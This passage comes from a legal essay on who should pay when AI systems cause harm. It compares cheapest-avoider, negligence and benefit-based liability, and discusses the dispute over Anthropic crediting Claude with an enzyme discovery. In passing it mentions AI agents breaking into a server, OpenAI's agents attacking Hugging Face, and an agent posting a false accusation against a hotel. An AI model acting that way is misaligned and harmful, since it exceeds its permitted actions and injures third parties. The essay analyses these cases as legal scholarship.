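Calabresi's rule would make the laboratory liable, since nobody else could have prevented that $2 million of harm so cheaply. But if the laboratory were strictly liable for all the remaining harm, it would face $3.2 million in costs with no income to cover them. It would probably keep the model private, and the public would lose far more than it saved. Under negligence, the laboratory would have to spend only the $200,000, which it might well do to protect its reputation. Identifying the cheapest avoider therefore doesn't settle how much that party should pay. Hylton's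 argument for negligence is strongest when the developer's reward share is zero.

Many makers of free models still gain something from them. A company might give away a model to attract engineers, sell computing services or force a rival to lower its prices. A court that based liability on benefit would have to decide whether these gains count and put a value on them.

### Taking credit for a discovery

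In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 copies of Claude had searched a DNA database for 21 hours. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a pattern of repeated DNA resembling CRISPR, the basis of a widely used gene-editing method. Nobody yet knows what the enzyme system does, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026).

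The announcement led to a dispute over credit, which Hunt covered for CNN in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) reports that other researchers say they have studied the same structures since 2022. One of them, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, had kept drafts of his University of Copenhagen dissertation on a private Claude account. He told CNN that Claude's discovery was "essentially the same finding". He doesn't allege that Anthropic deliberately took his work, and thinks it more plausible that people guided the search more than the company implied. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't read them, according to *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its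 own?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Irish Times.

A developer that credits a discovery to its model gains a reputation for building powerful models. It would be unfair if the same company could call its model an independent discoverer when announcing an enzyme and a mere tool when a customer's agent breaks into a server. But a company's publicity is poor evidence of who could have prevented an accident. Anthropic ran both the search and the laboratory tests, so it would be the natural party to hold liable for an accident in that laboratory, however much credit it gave Claude. If another laboratory used the same model and had an accident, the announcement would be of almost no use in deciding which of the two companies could have made the experiment safer. And if claims of autonomy led to liability, companies would presumably word their announcements more modestly and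 change nothing else.

Control would be difficult to establish even in this case. Anthropic says its staff supplied the initial prompt and did the later laboratory work. Ilya Finkelstein, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, points out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. A court applying Cohen Ganot's test would have to work out how much these people had directed the search before deciding who was liable. Mestre's complaint would remain after any ruling, because he wants recognition for earlier work, and making somebody else pay for harm wouldn't give him that.

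### Private and public benefits

Parchomovsky and Stein argue in *The Domain of Torts* that American courts already consider benefits when they decide who pays for an accident. In their account, courts look at who benefits from the activity, not how much. If an activity benefits only the person who does it, that person has to pay for harm from any unusual risk it creates. If it also benefits the public, courts compare the costs and benefits of precautions, much as in Hand's test, and a careful defendant owes nothing.

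In their example of a private benefit, a man named Arnold sets up a bouncy house for his daughter's birthday, and it blows away and does $2,000 of damage to a neighbour's porch. Such accidents happen at one party in a hundred, so the expected harm is only $20, much less than the fun is worth. Arnold still has to pay, unless bouncy houses are so common that the neighbours all impose the same risk on one another. By contrast, an airline whose passenger is hurt by a briefcase falling from an overhead compartment has to pay only if safer compartments would have been worth their cost. All passengers, including the injured one, benefit from fast and affordable flights.

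Arnold's case illustrates how liability can be fair without changing anyone's incentives. Suppose the party is worth $500 to him and ropes that would prevent the accident cost $30. The ropes cost more than the $20 of harm they would prevent, so he will hold the party without them whether or not he is liable, and his liability changes only who pays for the porch.

Applied to AI, the theory leads to almost the opposite of charging whoever gains most. A developer that sells a model to millions of people may earn billions of dollars from it, but it also provides a public benefit, which in Parchomovsky and Stein's account includes lower prices and more competition. It would therefore owe damages only if it had been careless. A traveller who saves an hour by having an AI agent book his holiday gains only a private benefit. If the agent posts a false accusation against a hotel while booking, he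 might have to pay even if he had been careful.

This leniency goes further than Hylton's and Ramakrishnan's arguments for negligence. Their arguments would offer little protection to a developer that collected nearly all of its model's value in fees, even if millions of people used the model.

Parchomovsky and Stein set out to describe how courts decide cases, and they admit that the line between private and public benefits is sometimes unclear. They think a court was wrong in 1931 to treat the storage of explosives as useful only to the company that stored them. The benefits of a consulting report for a single client could be classed as either private or public.

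The usual justification for leniency is also weaker for some victims than for others. A New York court reasoned in 1873 that a person harmed by a neighbour's machinery is compensated by "the general good, in which he shares". That reasoning is plausible when the harm is a little smoke from a factory that makes everyone's goods cheaper. But a company that loses $300,000 to a false accusation may save only a few hundred dollars a year from cheaper AI services, far too little to compensate it.

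### What courts would have to find out

The benefit-and-burden principle and the cheapest-avoider rule both make a company liable when it earns the money, runs the system and can repair it. Google was in this position with its AI Overviews, and so was OpenAI when its own agents attacked Hugging Face. Both principles would also have spared DuPont liability in the lawsuits over jaw implants. They give different results when customers take most of the gain from a model that only its developer can improve, or when the developer gives the model away.

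To apply the benefit-and-burden principle precisely, a court would need to know what each party had gained. Fees are easy to find in a company's accounts, but gains in reputation and advantages over rivals are not. The court would also have to decide whether a party with a twelfth of the gain owes a twelfth of the damages or all of them. A simpler rule that held every company with a commercial interest in the output liable would avoid most of this work, but it would often make companies pay for harm they could have done nothing about.

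Under the cheapest-avoider rule, a court would have to compare precautions that nobody took, using evidence that is mostly in the developer's files. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed an easier test in 1972, in which the court decides which party was better placed to weigh the cost of an accident against the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the answer. The court doesn't have to work out what the right precaution would have been.

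The developer is probably better placed to prevent invented accusations, because it can measure the error rate across a million reports, whereas a firm that writes 50 reports a year would expect one false accusation every 200 years. The firm is better placed to prevent errors caused by typing in the wrong figures. Legislators could decide this for each type of harm, so that developers and users would know before an accident which of them had to prevent it.

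A court with little evidence about precautions could still use profit to decide who should be liable at first. A company that earns money from a system has usually chosen to sell or use it, and is more likely than a volunteer to be able to pay. The court could presume that such a company is liable, but let it shift the loss to another party by proving that party could have prevented the harm at lower cost. If a retailer's AI agent did $2 million of damage to a supplier's server, the supplier could collect from the retailer without investigating how the agent worked. To shift the loss to the developer, the retailer would have to show that the developer could have prevented the damage at lower cost, and would need the developer's test results to do so.
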